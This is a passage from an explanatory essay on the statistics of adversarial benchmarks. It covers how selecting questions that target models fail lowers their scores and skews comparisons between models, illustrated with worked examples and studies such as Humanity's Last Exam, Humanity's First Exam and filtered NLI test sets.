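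The rise from 44% to 61% could easily be chance rather than learning, because the percentages come from only 43 questions, or about 11 per session. With 11 questions, the standard error of a 50% success rate is about 15 percentage points. The annotators could also skip passages that looked unpromising, and they didn't record how many they skipped. Sessions with two annotators showed no clear trend, at 57%, 60%, 58% and 62%, although the pairs were not always the same people.

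The verifier also affected the results. It accepted an answer if it shared enough words with the annotators' answer. For example, when the annotators asked what a film producer was working on, the model named the film *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy* instead of its sequel, and the verifier marked this correct. The annotators judged that they had defeated the model on 55 of the 100 questions, but the verifier counted 47. They also noticed that the model tended to give short answers, and started asking for things like the "full location" of a story. So some of what they learned was specific to this model and scoring rule.

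Annotators working alone spent almost 26 minutes per success, while workers on Adversarial NLI spent less than six. A lack of relevant training probably doesn't explain the difference, because the annotators had postgraduate degrees in linguistics and language processing. The tasks, models and working methods also differed, which makes it hard to explain the gap further.

Before the same competition started, the winning team listed language features and types of reasoning that might cause trouble, such as negation, lists and the order of events (Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022, *longhorns at DADC 2022*). They tested these in pilot experiments and used the most successful ones in their official questions. In one passage, a radio show, the Grand Ole Opry, moved to the Hillsboro Theatre in October 1934 and to the Dixie Tabernacle on June 13, 1936. The team asked where the show was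 on June 13, 1935. The model answered the Dixie Tabernacle, probably because the day and month matched.

The model failed the team's questions 62% of the time, before the organisers had validated them. This figure excludes the pilot questions, and the team sometimes skipped passages that didn't suit its strategies. It therefore measures how well a prepared team did on passages it chose to use, and a newcomer who had to write a question for every passage would probably have a lower success rate. The team took 5 to 10 minutes per passage and became faster with practice, but its success rate did not necessarily rise as well.

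*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) reports the longest comparison over rounds, with 20 rounds on the same ten passages. In each round, one group of workers wrote 550 sentences against a model that never changed. Another group wrote 550 against a model that the researchers retrained after every round on all the sentences that group had written so far. The success rate stayed roughly level against the fixed model and fell against the retrained one.

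Workers may be learning even though the success rate stays level. More than 100 workers took part in each group, and Wallace and colleagues attribute the ups and downs to different people working in different rounds. Someone who joins in round 20 has no practice from the earlier rounds. The researchers also had workers write ten sentences about a passage in one sitting, because they had found that this helped workers understand the model and led to harder sentences. That suggests some learning within a sitting, which a graph of success by round would not show.

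The retrained model improved faster than the writers did, but the small number of passages probably helped it. By the end, it had trained on hundreds of sentences about each passage. A project that uses new passages in every round, as Adversarial NLI did, would give the model less chance to learn the specific facts that writers ask about.

### Success by version number

As of 2026, few studies report how often human writers succeed on the first, second or third version of an item. The lie-detection experiment is the closest recent example, because each person rewrote a single account up to ten times. People made 52.7% of the deceptive accounts pass as truthful and 52.2% of the truthful ones pass as deceptive. On average, they reached their best version after about 4.5 attempts.

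A constant 7% chance of success per version would also give a total of about 52% after ten versions, so the total alone does not show that people used the feedback. Pfründer and colleagues report that in successful attempts the classifier's confidence fell gradually from one version to the next, as we would expect if people were learning which changes worked. However, every successful attempt ends with low confidence in the original label, so we would inevitably see some decline if we looked only at successes.

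People may also succeed by changing what the text says. Pfründer and colleagues therefore had other participants judge whether each rewritten account still fit a summary of the original, and excluded the 70 lowest-rated human attempts, almost a quarter of those remaining. The 52% figures apply only to the attempts they kept. A benchmark that counted every change of label as a success could report a quite different rate.

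The success rate of each version is easier to record when a model writes the questions. *AdversaBench* reports that all 45 of its starting prompts made the target model fail within five iterations. The first iteration was enough for 90% of the reasoning and tool-use prompts, but only 40% of the instruction-following prompts. These percentages seem to come from the 30 prompts in the original pilot, ten of each type. The instruction-following prompts took 2.4 iterations on average, and the others took 1.1.

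The eventual success rate of 100% does not show this difference, so the paper recommends also reporting the number of iterations. But the figures are not evidence that the attacking model learned. A constant 40% chance of success per iteration would defeat the target on 92% of prompts by the fifth iteration, so success on all 15 instruction prompts would not be surprising. If the first iteration failed, a different model did the rewriting from the second iteration onward, which could also raise the success rate without any learning.

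AdversaBench's results are also weak evidence of how human writers would do against a leading model. The target was a deliberately weak Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The first iteration already uses an altered prompt, so its success rate does not measure how often the target would have failed the original. A weak model might well fail one of the original prompts, which asks for both a summary in exactly three sentences and a detailed explanation.

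### When the number of versions is missing

If we know the limit on versions, we can convert a cumulative success rate F back into an equivalent constant rate per version:

q = 1 − (1 − F)^(1/k)

A cumulative success rate of 67% corresponds to a rate per version of 67% if writers had one try at each question, 20% if they had five, 10% if they had ten and about 4% if they had thirty. The same published figure could therefore describe a model that fails on most versions or on very few.

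The success rate per task can be much higher than the success rate per attempt. In *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), people trying to get a model to break its instructions succeeded on 36.2% of tasks but only 1.5% of attempts, with about 33 attempts per task. The per-task rate is more useful for assessing the risk from a determined attacker, and the per-attempt rate for estimating how often a single attempt works.

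Roughly 19% of attempts to write a question for Humanity's Last Exam got past the models. We don't know which attempts were versions of the same question, so we can't calculate how many questions eventually got past them or whether later versions did better than earlier ones.

Even without a stated limit on revisions, the cumulative success rate is an upper bound on the success rate for first drafts, because revisions can only add successes. If writers eventually made a model fail on 67% of their questions, it failed on at most 67% of their first drafts, and possibly far fewer.

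## How much does selection on failure lower a score by itself?

Selecting questions that a model fails can lower its score a lot, even if nobody rewrites a question. Suppose we test a model on a pool of ordinary questions and keep only the questions it gets wrong. Any model would score 0% on the questions left, however well it did on the full pool, so that score doesn't measure the model's ability.

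Re-run accuracy, the target model's score when it answers the surviving questions again, is more informative. Because a language model's answers vary between tries, the model will get some of these questions right the second time. We can calculate how many if we know how reliably it answers each question.

### A pool of 1,000 questions

Let p be the model's chance of answering an item correctly. Suppose the candidate pool has 800 easier items with p = 0.9 and 200 harder items with p = 0.1. On average, the model answers 720 of the easier items and 20 of the harder ones correctly, so it scores 74% on the pool. It fails 80 easier items and 180 harder ones, and these 260 items become the benchmark.

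If the model answers the 260 items again, we should expect 72 correct answers on the easier items and 18 on the harder ones, for a total of 90 out of 260, or 35%. Without any change to the questions, the same model therefore scores 74% on the pool, 0% at selection and 35% on the re-run.

The general formula follows from the same steps. An item enters the benchmark with probability 1 − p, and the model then answers it correctly with probability p, so

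re-run accuracy = E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p]

where E is the average over the candidate pool. In the example, p(1 − p) is 0.09 for both kinds of item and the average of 1 − p is 0.26, which gives 35% again. The formula assumes that p stays the same between tries and that one try at an item does not influence the next.

We can also write re-run accuracy as P − V / (1 − P), where P is the pool score and V is the variance of p across items. This version is useful because it shows that the pool score alone doesn't determine the result. The variance also matters, as these three pools illustrate:

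| Pool | Pool score | At selection | Re-run after one failure | Re-run after two failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every item has p = 0.74 | 74% | 0% | 74% | 74% |
| 80% of items have p = 0.9, 20% have p = 0.1 | 74% | 0% | 35% | 14% |
| 74% of items have p = 1, 26% have p = 0 | 74% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If all items are equally difficult for the model, selection only picks out items the model missed by chance, and the score returns to 74%. If the model gets each item either always right or always wrong, the score stays at zero.

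The last column of the table shows the results when an item is kept only if the model fails it twice. In the middle pool, only 8 of the 800 easier items remain, along with 162 of the harder ones, and re-run accuracy falls to 14%. Requiring a third failure would lower it to about 10%, because almost every remaining item would be a harder one. It can't fall below 10%, because the model still answers the harder items correctly a tenth of the time.

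### Regression to the mean

Statisticians call the rise from 0% to 35% regression to the mean. If we choose items because of an extreme result, the next result will usually be less extreme, since chance contributed to the first one. The 80 easier items are in the benchmark mostly because the model missed them by chance. The same effect would lower the model's score on the 740 items it got right, from 100% to about 88% on a second try.

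This can easily make a model appear to have improved when it hasn't. Suppose the developer releases an update that changes nothing important, and the new version scores 35% on the 260 items. The old version scored 0% at selection, but the fair comparison is with its re-run accuracy, which is also 35%.

The fall from 74% to 35%, by contrast, will not disappear if we run the model again, because the harder items make up 20% of the pool but 69% of the benchmark. The benchmark is harder for this model than the pool is, although the model is no worse. Some of the items kept after repeated failures may have wrong answer keys, since correct answers to those items are marked wrong every time.

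### A model that repeats its mistakes

The target model in Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering, a set of questions about photographs, is close to the bottom row of the table. It chooses from a fixed list of answers and should give the same answer each time it sees the same photograph and question. When Sheng and colleagues ran it again on some of the items where the human answers agreed completely, it scored 0.08% on the validation set and 0.1% on the test set, so almost none of its failures were due to chance.

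On the whole test set, however, the target model scored 10.33%. If its answers hadn't changed, the most likely explanation is a change in the grading. During collection, two or three people judged whether the model's answer was wrong, but Sheng and colleagues used answers from ten people for the final scores. If a question is ambiguous, some of those ten may well give the answer that the earlier checkers rejected. A model that gives the same answers again can therefore score above zero on a re-run because of inconsistent grading.

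Sheng and colleagues also trained a second copy of the target model with a different random seed, so the chance elements of training differed. The two copies scored similarly on ordinary questions, at 71% and 74%. But the new copy scored 26.64% on the adversarial test set, well above the 10.33% of the copy used to select the questions. A trained copy may repeat its own mistakes every time it is tested, while another copy makes somewhat different ones. The new copy's score is therefore more relevant than a re-test of the original copy if we want to know about the training method and not about one particular copy.

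Part of the gap may have another cause. Sheng and colleagues point out that they used the adversarial validation set to choose the best version of every model except the target, including the retrained copy. They couldn't do this for the target model because the set didn't exist until people had written questions against that model.

### Non-zero scores on Humanity's Last Exam

Among the target models for Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished exam, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Phan and colleagues describe these low scores as "partially by design" and attribute the remaining correct answers to noise, since a model may guess wrong on one attempt and right on another.

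Phan and colleagues decided to keep the questions that a target model got right on the re-run. Removing them would have brought that model's score back to zero only until the next run. It would also have made the exam harder, because the model would have had to fail each remaining question twice, as in the worked example.

Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions could explain much of the target models' scores. About 24% of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options each. A model that guessed at random on these and got everything else wrong would score up to 4.8%, which is close to the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The *Nature* version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, reports higher accuracy on multiple-choice questions than on those with exact answers.

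The final scores don't cleanly measure re-run accuracy, because the selection rule for multiple-choice questions allowed one correct answer, reviewers edited some questions after selection, and the grading model changed from GPT-4o to o3-mini. So we can't say how many of the correct answers were due to chance.

Phan and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero wherever they could. The o1 model only runs at a temperature of 1, and it scored highest of the four models. We would expect this if randomness turned some wrong answers into right ones, but o1 was also the strongest at reasoning, so its score could just as well reflect ability.

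Phan and colleagues warn that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress. If a new model scored 6% where an older target model had scored 3%, question selection alone could explain the difference. Selection can't explain the much larger gains since then. GPT-5 scored 25.3% in the *Nature* version, and systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)* puts Claude Fable 5 at about 53% by mid-2026.

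### Humanity's First Exam

A benchmark built from model failures can still produce high scores. For example, the best models answer almost all of Humanity's First Exam correctly.

Kelly and colleagues began with elementary mistakes by new models that people had shared on social media. They expanded these into a pilot set of 500 prompts, which they sorted into 23 narrow skills, such as basic arithmetic or following a formatting rule. They then wrote new starting questions, or seeds, for each skill. Each seed had to be simple to explain and easy for an ordinary person to answer, and a leading model's wrong answer had to look absurd. One public example shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

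Each seed also had to get at least one wrong answer in 20 tries, four by each of five models. Kelly and colleagues tested the seeds in May and June 2026 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In total, 321 seeds met all the requirements. The finished exam has 136 families of four prompts, covering 20 of the skills. Faisal (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that each family consists of a seed and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic.

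Requiring at least one error in 20 tries can let through seeds that the models almost always answer correctly. If all five models answer a seed correctly 98% of the time and the tries are independent, the seed still has about a one-in-three chance of passing (1 − 0.98²⁰). At 99% accuracy, the chance is 18%.

Humanity's Last Exam had much stricter requirements, since every target model had to fail a question with an exact answer. We can compare the two rules on an invented pool of 1,000 items. Each of five models has a 98% chance of correctly answering each of 900 items and a 50% chance on each of the other 100, so its expected score on the pool is about 93%.

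How much selection on failure lowers the score depends on the rule. If an item is kept after at least one error in 20 tries, about 299 of the easier items and all 100 of the harder ones remain. Each model's re-run accuracy is then 86%, 7 points below the pool score. If an item is kept only when all five models fail on the first try, about three items remain, nearly all of them harder, and re-run accuracy is 50%, 43 points below the pool score.

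On the actual exam, the top five of the 18 models tested scored between 96% and 98% on a single try. The loose filter is one reason the scores are so high. Another is that Kelly and colleagues required an error only on the seeds, not on the three variations in each family. The leading models were also newer than those in the filter. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 97.8%, while the filter used GPT-5.5.

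Kelly and colleagues mainly wanted to measure consistency, so their main score is much stricter. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four tries, for 16 correct answers in total. On this measure the top five models averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. The weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. When models needed only one success in four tries, the top five scored 100%, so they could solve every family but did not always do so.

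The scoring rule causes the drop from about 97% to 85.8%, and it would cause some drop on any set of questions that a model sometimes gets wrong. The drop would be larger if errors were spread evenly, because a model with a 97% chance of getting each answer right would then complete only 61% of families. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the same calculation gives 70%, but the model completed 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in a small number of families.

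In *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (2026), Rojas argues that a model with a small error rate can still fail most multi-step tasks, because the errors compound. If errors are independent and the model is 97% accurate at each step, a task needs 23 steps before the model fails more often than not. But if errors are concentrated in certain kinds of step, the average error rate is a poor guide to how often a particular task will fail, because a short task that includes one of those steps could fail more often than a long task that includes none.

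The consistency score also doesn't estimate how reliable models are on simple questions in general. The filter removed seeds that all five models answered correctly 20 times out of 20, and we would expect the newer models to be most reliable on those questions. A random sample of equally simple questions would probably give a higher score. The size of the difference depends on how many seeds the filter removed.

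Selection probably affected the human scores too, but in the opposite direction. Faisal reports that each seed in the final set was answered correctly by at least three of four human raters, and that the raters averaged 90.8%. If that average comes from the same answers, it could not have been lower than 75%, however hard people found the original candidates. The seeds had to cause at least one model error and be ones most raters got right, so the gap between 97% and 90.8% doesn't show that models have overtaken people on easy questions.

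Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Most involved position or direction, or miscounted objects. Rojas reports that 316 of the 544 prompts (58%) included an image, so visual mistakes are more common than the mix of prompts alone would suggest. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

Google is collecting more questions through a public competition that runs until 15 December 2026, with $50,000 in prizes. Entrants submit everyday questions that current models get wrong. If one wrong answer were enough to qualify, an entrant could keep asking easy questions until a model happened to get one wrong. Running each entry several more times would show which failures are likely to recur.

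### A harder mix or a worse model?

When a score falls after a benchmark becomes harder, the fall may reflect the new mix of items, a real change in the model, or both. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (2023), show how to separate the two in some cases. They divide the items into bands of difficulty and write the total score as

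score = Σ (share of items in band h) × (accuracy in band h)

Selecting harder items changes the share of items in each difficulty band, while a change in the model changes its accuracy within the bands. If the items in each band are still a random sample of the original items of that difficulty, we can recover the model's score on the original benchmark by weighting its accuracy in each band of the harder benchmark by that band's original share.

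Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tested this on three sets of small images, including CIFAR10, which has 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes. They defined an image's difficulty as the average error of a group of existing models on it. They then built a harder dataset in which half the images were a random sample and half were the hardest of those they had held back. Finally, they trained two kinds of neural network on the original and harder datasets and compared the scores:

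| CIFAR10 network | Trained and tested on original mix | Trained and tested on harder mix | Trained on harder mix, tested on original | Estimate of the previous column from reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 77.1% | 69.1% | 76.7% | 76.4% |
| Simpler network | 43.2% | 26.6% | 33.8% | 33.6% |

The change in the test images accounts for almost all of the 8-point fall in the score of the convolutional network, a type designed for images. On the original mix, the version trained on harder images scores only 0.4 points below the version trained on that mix, which is less than the variation between repeated experiments.

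The simpler network loses almost 17 points, and only about 7 of them are due to the harder test. The other 9 are a real loss, because the network also does worse on the original images. We could not tell from the overall scores on the harder benchmark that one network had stayed about the same and the other had got worse. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy at each level of difficulty instead of a single average.

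Their method also recovers the pool score in the worked example. Of the 260 surviving items, 31% are easier and 69% are harder, and on a re-run the model still gets 90% of the easier items and 10% of the harder ones right. Weighting those two rates by the groups' original shares of the pool, 80% and 20%, gives 74%. This works because all the items in a group have the same p, so chance alone decides which of them the model fails.

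Reweighting the bands would not work for a model that always gives the same answer to the same question. It would score 0% in every band of a benchmark made from its own failures, so no choice of weights could produce 74%. Reweighting works only if the selection depends on difficulty alone, as measured by other models, and not on what this model gets wrong.

Even a small departure from random sampling can cause errors. In one experiment, Mehrbakhsh and colleagues chose equal numbers of hard images from each class, which changed the kinds of images in each band. On a set of clothing pictures, the method then estimated the simpler network's score on the original images as 78.8%, when it was actually 75.0%.

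Human revision is much further from random sampling. In the library example, the writer made a question about a due date harder by adding a rule that Mondays don't count. The new question may be as hard as some ordinary calendar question, but it is not a random draw from questions of that difficulty, and other writers would have made different changes. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues say that the original score can't be recovered when people construct hard items this way. To learn how the model does on ordinary questions, researchers would need to test it on the first drafts, including those that writers never managed to revise into questions the model failed.

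## Can such a benchmark rank models fairly?

A benchmark whose scores are too low could still rank models correctly if the choice of questions lowers every model's score by about the same amount. Usually the target model, which the questions were revised to defeat, loses the most. The ranking is fairer when the other models fail more of the same questions.

### Two equally good models

In the earlier pool of 800 easier and 200 harder items, the target model scores 74% overall but only 35% when it answers the 260 accepted items again. Suppose a rival model also finds 800 of the items easier and 200 harder, with the same 90% and 10% chances of answering them correctly, so it scores 74% on the pool as well. But the items it finds harder are random and unrelated to the ones the target finds harder.

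For the rival, the 260 accepted items are a random sample of the pool. About 208 are easier and 52 are harder, so we should expect it to answer 192 correctly, or 74%. That would put it 39 points above the target on the benchmark, although the two models are equally good on the pool. Even a much weaker rival that scored 40% on the pool would beat the target if its failures were unrelated to the target's.

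Real models are rarely this different, because some questions are hard for almost all of them. Suppose 100 items are hard for both models, and each model's other 100 harder items are scattered at random among the rest. The rival then scores 56% on the accepted items. If the models have 150 hard items in common, the rival scores 46%, and if they have all 200 in common, it scores 35%, the same as the target. The general formula is

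rival's score on accepted items = R − C / (1 − P)

where R and P are the pool scores of the rival and the target, and C is the covariance, across items, between the two models' chances of answering correctly. If their failures are unrelated, C is zero and the rival loses nothing. The formula for re-run accuracy is the special case in which the rival is the target itself.

A model that shares the target's training data or base model will probably have a high C and lose almost as many points as the target. This makes the comparison between those two models fairer, but it puts both at a disadvantage against models less like the target.

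### How similar are models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on two large collections of benchmark results and a task involving résumés. When two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, especially if they had the same developer or base architecture, or were similar in size. Two closely related Llama models did so 97% of the time. More accurate models also agreed more, so the leading models may share more weaknesses than their separate developers would suggest.

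This measure differs slightly from the one that matters for ranking, because it describes which wrong answer models give when both fail, while C depends on how often they fail the same items. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares errors more directly. It reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes/no forecasting questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one reason. These correlations probably overstate the models' shared weaknesses, because the study measures every forecast against the same outcome, and a surprising event makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction.

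Models also fail some of the same difficult science questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all failed six of 46 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level test. The sample is small, and the paper lists flawed questions and shared training data as possible causes. If an answer key is wrong, every model that knows the right answer fails that question, which raises C even though the models share no weakness.

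### Filtering test data with 18 different models

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) provide the main controlled evidence in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered the same test data using each of 18 models in turn as the target, and ranked all 18 models on each filtered version. Any consistent change in the ranking between versions must therefore come from the choice of target.

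The models included several sizes of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Two of the four datasets, MNLI and SNLI, test natural language inference, and the other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, contain multiple-choice commonsense questions. None of these datasets had items selected against a model.

Phang and colleagues adapted AFLite, the filtering algorithm behind WinoGrande, so that the test items could not influence the filter. As in WinoGrande, the filter used numerical representations of the items, which here came from the target model after training on a small part of the training data. The researchers trained 64 simple classifiers on random subsets of the training items and removed every test item that at least 75% of the classifiers labelled correctly. They also removed easy training items, and repeated the procedure until few of these were left. For most target models, the first pass alone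 removed more than half of the test items.

The researchers ranked 18 models, all separate copies trained on the full training data. A target model and its ranked copy therefore had the same base model but different later training. The researchers averaged their results over three training runs and three filtering runs.

Stronger target models generally produced harder test sets. On the full MNLI test data, most models scored between 80% and 90%. On the data filtered with the strongest model, a large version of DeBERTa, no model scored above 45%, while random guessing would score about 33%. On the two commonsense datasets, the scores fell less, and most models stayed well above chance.

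The weakest models were a partial exception, doing slightly better on three of the datasets when the target was stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on simple cues, so a filter based on a weak model keeps the items where those cues mislead. A stronger target gets some of these items right, so the filter removes them.

The ranking of the models changed with the choice of target, especially on MNLI and SNLI. After the strongest filters, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45% on these datasets, so the average gap between adjacent models in the ranking was at most 0.6 percentage points. If 1,000 items had remained, the standard error of each score would have been about 1.5 points. We would expect chance alone to change the order a lot, and Phang and colleagues offer this as one explanation. On the commonsense datasets, stronger models still tended to rank higher,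 although the exact order varied.

When the target and the ranked model had the same base, no model rose, and all but the weakest, which had no room to fall, dropped several places. This is harder to explain by chance because, although the top model could only fall, models in the middle could have moved either way. It is good evidence that filtering hurts the target and its close relatives more than other models of similar ability.

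People also disagreed more about the surviving items. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI test item, and both datasets only included items on which at least three agreed, so the lowest possible agreement was 60%. Average agreement was about 88% before filtering and 73% after the strongest filter. A model's rank can therefore depend on how often it agrees with the majority on questions that people dispute.

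### Questions that people wrote against a model

Phang and colleagues also ran a smaller test on two datasets that people had written to make specific models fail. Adversarial NLI was written against BERT-large and later RoBERTa-large. AdversarialQA, which asks questions about short passages, has separate sets written against three models, including those two.

The models were trained on ordinary data, without adversarial questions. About half of them scored at chance on the first round of Adversarial NLI, while the stronger models did significantly better. On the second and third rounds, most models scored at chance and only the largest DeBERTa models did better. RoBERTa-large, which the questions in those rounds were written to fool, scored well below chance.

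RoBERTa-large scored below chance, so it must have been repeating mistakes that the writers had found. The writers had faced a different copy, which Nie and colleagues had also trained on earlier adversarial rounds. As with the retrained photograph model of Sheng and colleagues, many of the weaknesses carried over to a new copy.

On AdversarialQA, too, models generally did worse on the sets written against stronger targets. But Phang and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from either dataset. Only two of their 18 models had served as targets, and neither was among the strongest models in the filtering experiment, where the rankings changed most. Nobody had repeated the human writing with 18 different targets because it is expensive. The results show that both methods can put the target at a disadvantage, but not which does so more.

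### Ranking artifacts

Bowman, a co-author of the filtering study, calls these effects ranking artifacts, patterns in a ranking that are "predictable but not due to model ability". If a test set contains only questions that one model failed, that model scores zero by design and sufficiently similar models score low. Bowman concludes that such test sets cannot show how models compare, and rejects their absolute scores for related reasons.

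The argument is convincing for the target model, although its score usually rises above zero when it answers the questions again. The argument is weaker for models that are all equally unlike the target. In the worked example, two rivals with pool scores of 74% and 60%, whose failures are unrelated to the target's, would each keep the same score on the accepted items, so the benchmark would rank them correctly. Phang and colleagues are more cautious than Bowman, and write that their findings do not rule out adversarial test sets.

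Bowman accepts the method for comparing the robustness of a known set of models. This could be fair if each model were the target for an equal share of the items, so that all had a similar handicap. Readers could learn little from the ranking about a model added later, because no items would target it.

### Evidence from current models

As of December 2026, there seems to be no study on current models as thorough as the one from 2021, but *Benchmarks in Leipzig* provides data for a small version of the same test. Nine configurations of recent models each attempted its 100 research-level mathematics questions once in September 2026, and the paper reports, for each pair, how many questions both solved. We can use these counts to calculate how each model would score on only the questions that another model failed. The table shows these scores for six of the configurations, with GPT-6 Sol and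 Claude Opus 5 each as the target.

| Model | All 100 questions | The 14 that GPT-6 Sol failed | The 25 that Claude Opus 5 failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91 | 5 (36%) | 19 (76%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90 | 8 (57%) | 18 (72%) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 86 | 0 | 18 (72%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85 | 9 (64%) | 12 (48%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 79 | 8 (57%) | 9 (36%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75 | 7 (50%) | 0 |

GPT-6 Astra comes first on the full set, but falls behind all three Claude models on the questions that GPT-6 Sol failed. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are only one question apart on the full set, but on the questions that Claude Opus 5 failed, GPT-6 Sol gets 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 gets 48%. We would expect this if models from the same developer shared more weaknesses.

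The exact order is unreliable because it rests on only 14 or 25 questions, and some of the failures in a single run would not recur. A shared developer is only a rough guide to similarity, since GPT-5.6 Sol did as well as Claude Fable 5.1 on GPT-6 Sol's failures. The calculation also only selects from finished questions, and writers who revised new ones against GPT-6 Sol might exploit its weaknesses more thoroughly.

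Published leaderboards provide weaker evidence, because we rarely know how the models would rank on similar questions that weren't selected for making models fail. On Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues reported scores of 2.7% for GPT-4o, a target model, and 3.0% for Grok 2, which was not a target. With 2,500 questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Two other target models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored above Grok 2.

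o1, a target model, scored 8.0%, while o3-mini, which was not a target, scored 13.4%. This larger gap fits better with the idea that target models are handicapped. But the two scores aren't fully comparable, because o3-mini answered only the text questions. As the newer model, o3-mini may also have been better at those questions.

*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, shows how a benchmark's developers can check for this kind of bias. Its developers kept harmful questions that at least two of five model families refused to answer, which should raise those families' safety scores. They then compared 15 models from the families used in filtering with three models from other families. The difference was large, but the paper attributes it mainly to the Claude and GPT models in the first group, which were strong on safety anyway. A more specific check is whether Claude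 Sonnet 4, the only exact model used in both filtering and evaluation, scores higher than closely related models.

Filtering can leave a ranking almost unchanged. *MMGist* (2026) cut a pool of 23,250 questions about images to 7,262, partly by removing those that models could answer without looking closely at the image. The average score of 27 current models fell by 20.3 points, but their order barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The top three stayed the same, and 25 of the 27 models moved by at most two places.

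One likely reason for the difference from MNLI is that filtering did not bring the MMGist scores closer together. The gap between the averages of the top five and bottom five models grew from 26.9 to 32.3 points, and the best model still scored 65.2%. The filter also screened questions for both weaknesses and difficulty, rather than keeping the ones a single model failed.

Models with close scores can change places even when the overall ranking is stable. Zheng and Yang (2026) studied this in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, using five benchmarks and many models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. They looked for items on which some families did unusually well or badly, given how those models did on other items. They then kept the half of the items with the smallest family differences, while preserving the mix of subjects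 and difficulty.

The overall order hardly changed, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs of models from different families swapped places. But among pairs that had been within one percentage point, 31% to 47% swapped on four of the benchmarks. With random halves of the same size and mix, only 11% to 25% of these pairs swapped. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, about a third swapped in both cases.

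Zheng and Yang show that a lead of less than one point often depends on which items happen to be included, even when nobody has tried to make a particular model fail. No model family gained consistently across the benchmarks. Zheng and Yang did not select items against a target model, so their results don't measure how much such selection handicaps the target.

### Using several target models

One response is to use several target models that differ from each other, so that the benchmark doesn't depend on the weaknesses of one. How well this works depends on the rule for combining them. To compare some rules, suppose 100 items in the pool of 1,000 are hard for every model, and each model has another 100 hard items of its own among the rest. All models score 74% on the pool. These are the expected results:

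| Target models and rule | Items accepted | Each target on a re-run | A rival not used as a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, which must fail | 260 | 35% | 56% |
| Two, which must both fail | 113 | 21% | 30% |
| Five, which must all fail | 59 | 10% | 10% |
| Four, of which at most two may answer correctly | 247 | 44% | 52% |
| Five, each the only target for a fifth of the items | 260 | 52% | 56% |

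Requiring all the targets to fail removes the handicap in this example, because almost all the remaining items are hard for every model. But then all models score about 10%, and a better model would have little chance to score higher. The method also works only if such items exist. If the models' hard items overlapped only by chance, each target would still score 35% and the rival 74%, however many targets had to fail.

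A rule that doesn't require every model to fail keeps more questions that separate models. *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, started with 2,200 generated questions. Its developers tested four models on them, from Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, and kept for manual review the 1,013 questions that at most two models answered correctly. All four models failed 147 of these, which the developers treated as possibly hard, ambiguous or invalid, since a bad question would also make every model fail.

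*Benchmarks in Leipzig* used five target models from different developers and accepted a question if at most three answered it correctly. A question that only GPT-5.5 could solve was therefore acceptable, so one model could score well above the others. In the initial run, GPT-5.5 solved 44 of the 100 questions, while the other four models each solved between 6 and 15. It is less clear how much the selection process lowered the target models' scores, because many writers kept revising their questions after meeting the requirement.

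Splitting the items between targets works best in the example. Each target does badly on the fifth written against it, but on the rest it is in the same position as any other model the questions weren't written against. Scores on each part also show how much each target loses on its own items. AdversarialQA has a similar structure, with a separate set for each of its three targets. The disadvantage is that writers have to produce enough questions against every target for the separate scores to be useful.

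None of these rules helps much if the target models are too similar. For *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) revised whole reasoning tasks until two models each scored below 70%, but both were from Google's Gemini family. One task asked for the value of a logical expression. Making the expression longer didn't help, because the model could evaluate it with a line of Python, so the developers included statements in words. Setting a threshold for whole tasks reduces the effect of chance failures on single items. But the developers still learned what was difficult from two closely related models, and the extra difficulty may affect other model families differently.

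Phang and colleagues suggest combining different targets or weighting items by which targets get them wrong. They expect this to reduce the handicap and perhaps make the ranking more stable, at a higher cost. It would not solve the problem of contentious items, because too many were selected with every target they tried.

### Leaving the target models out

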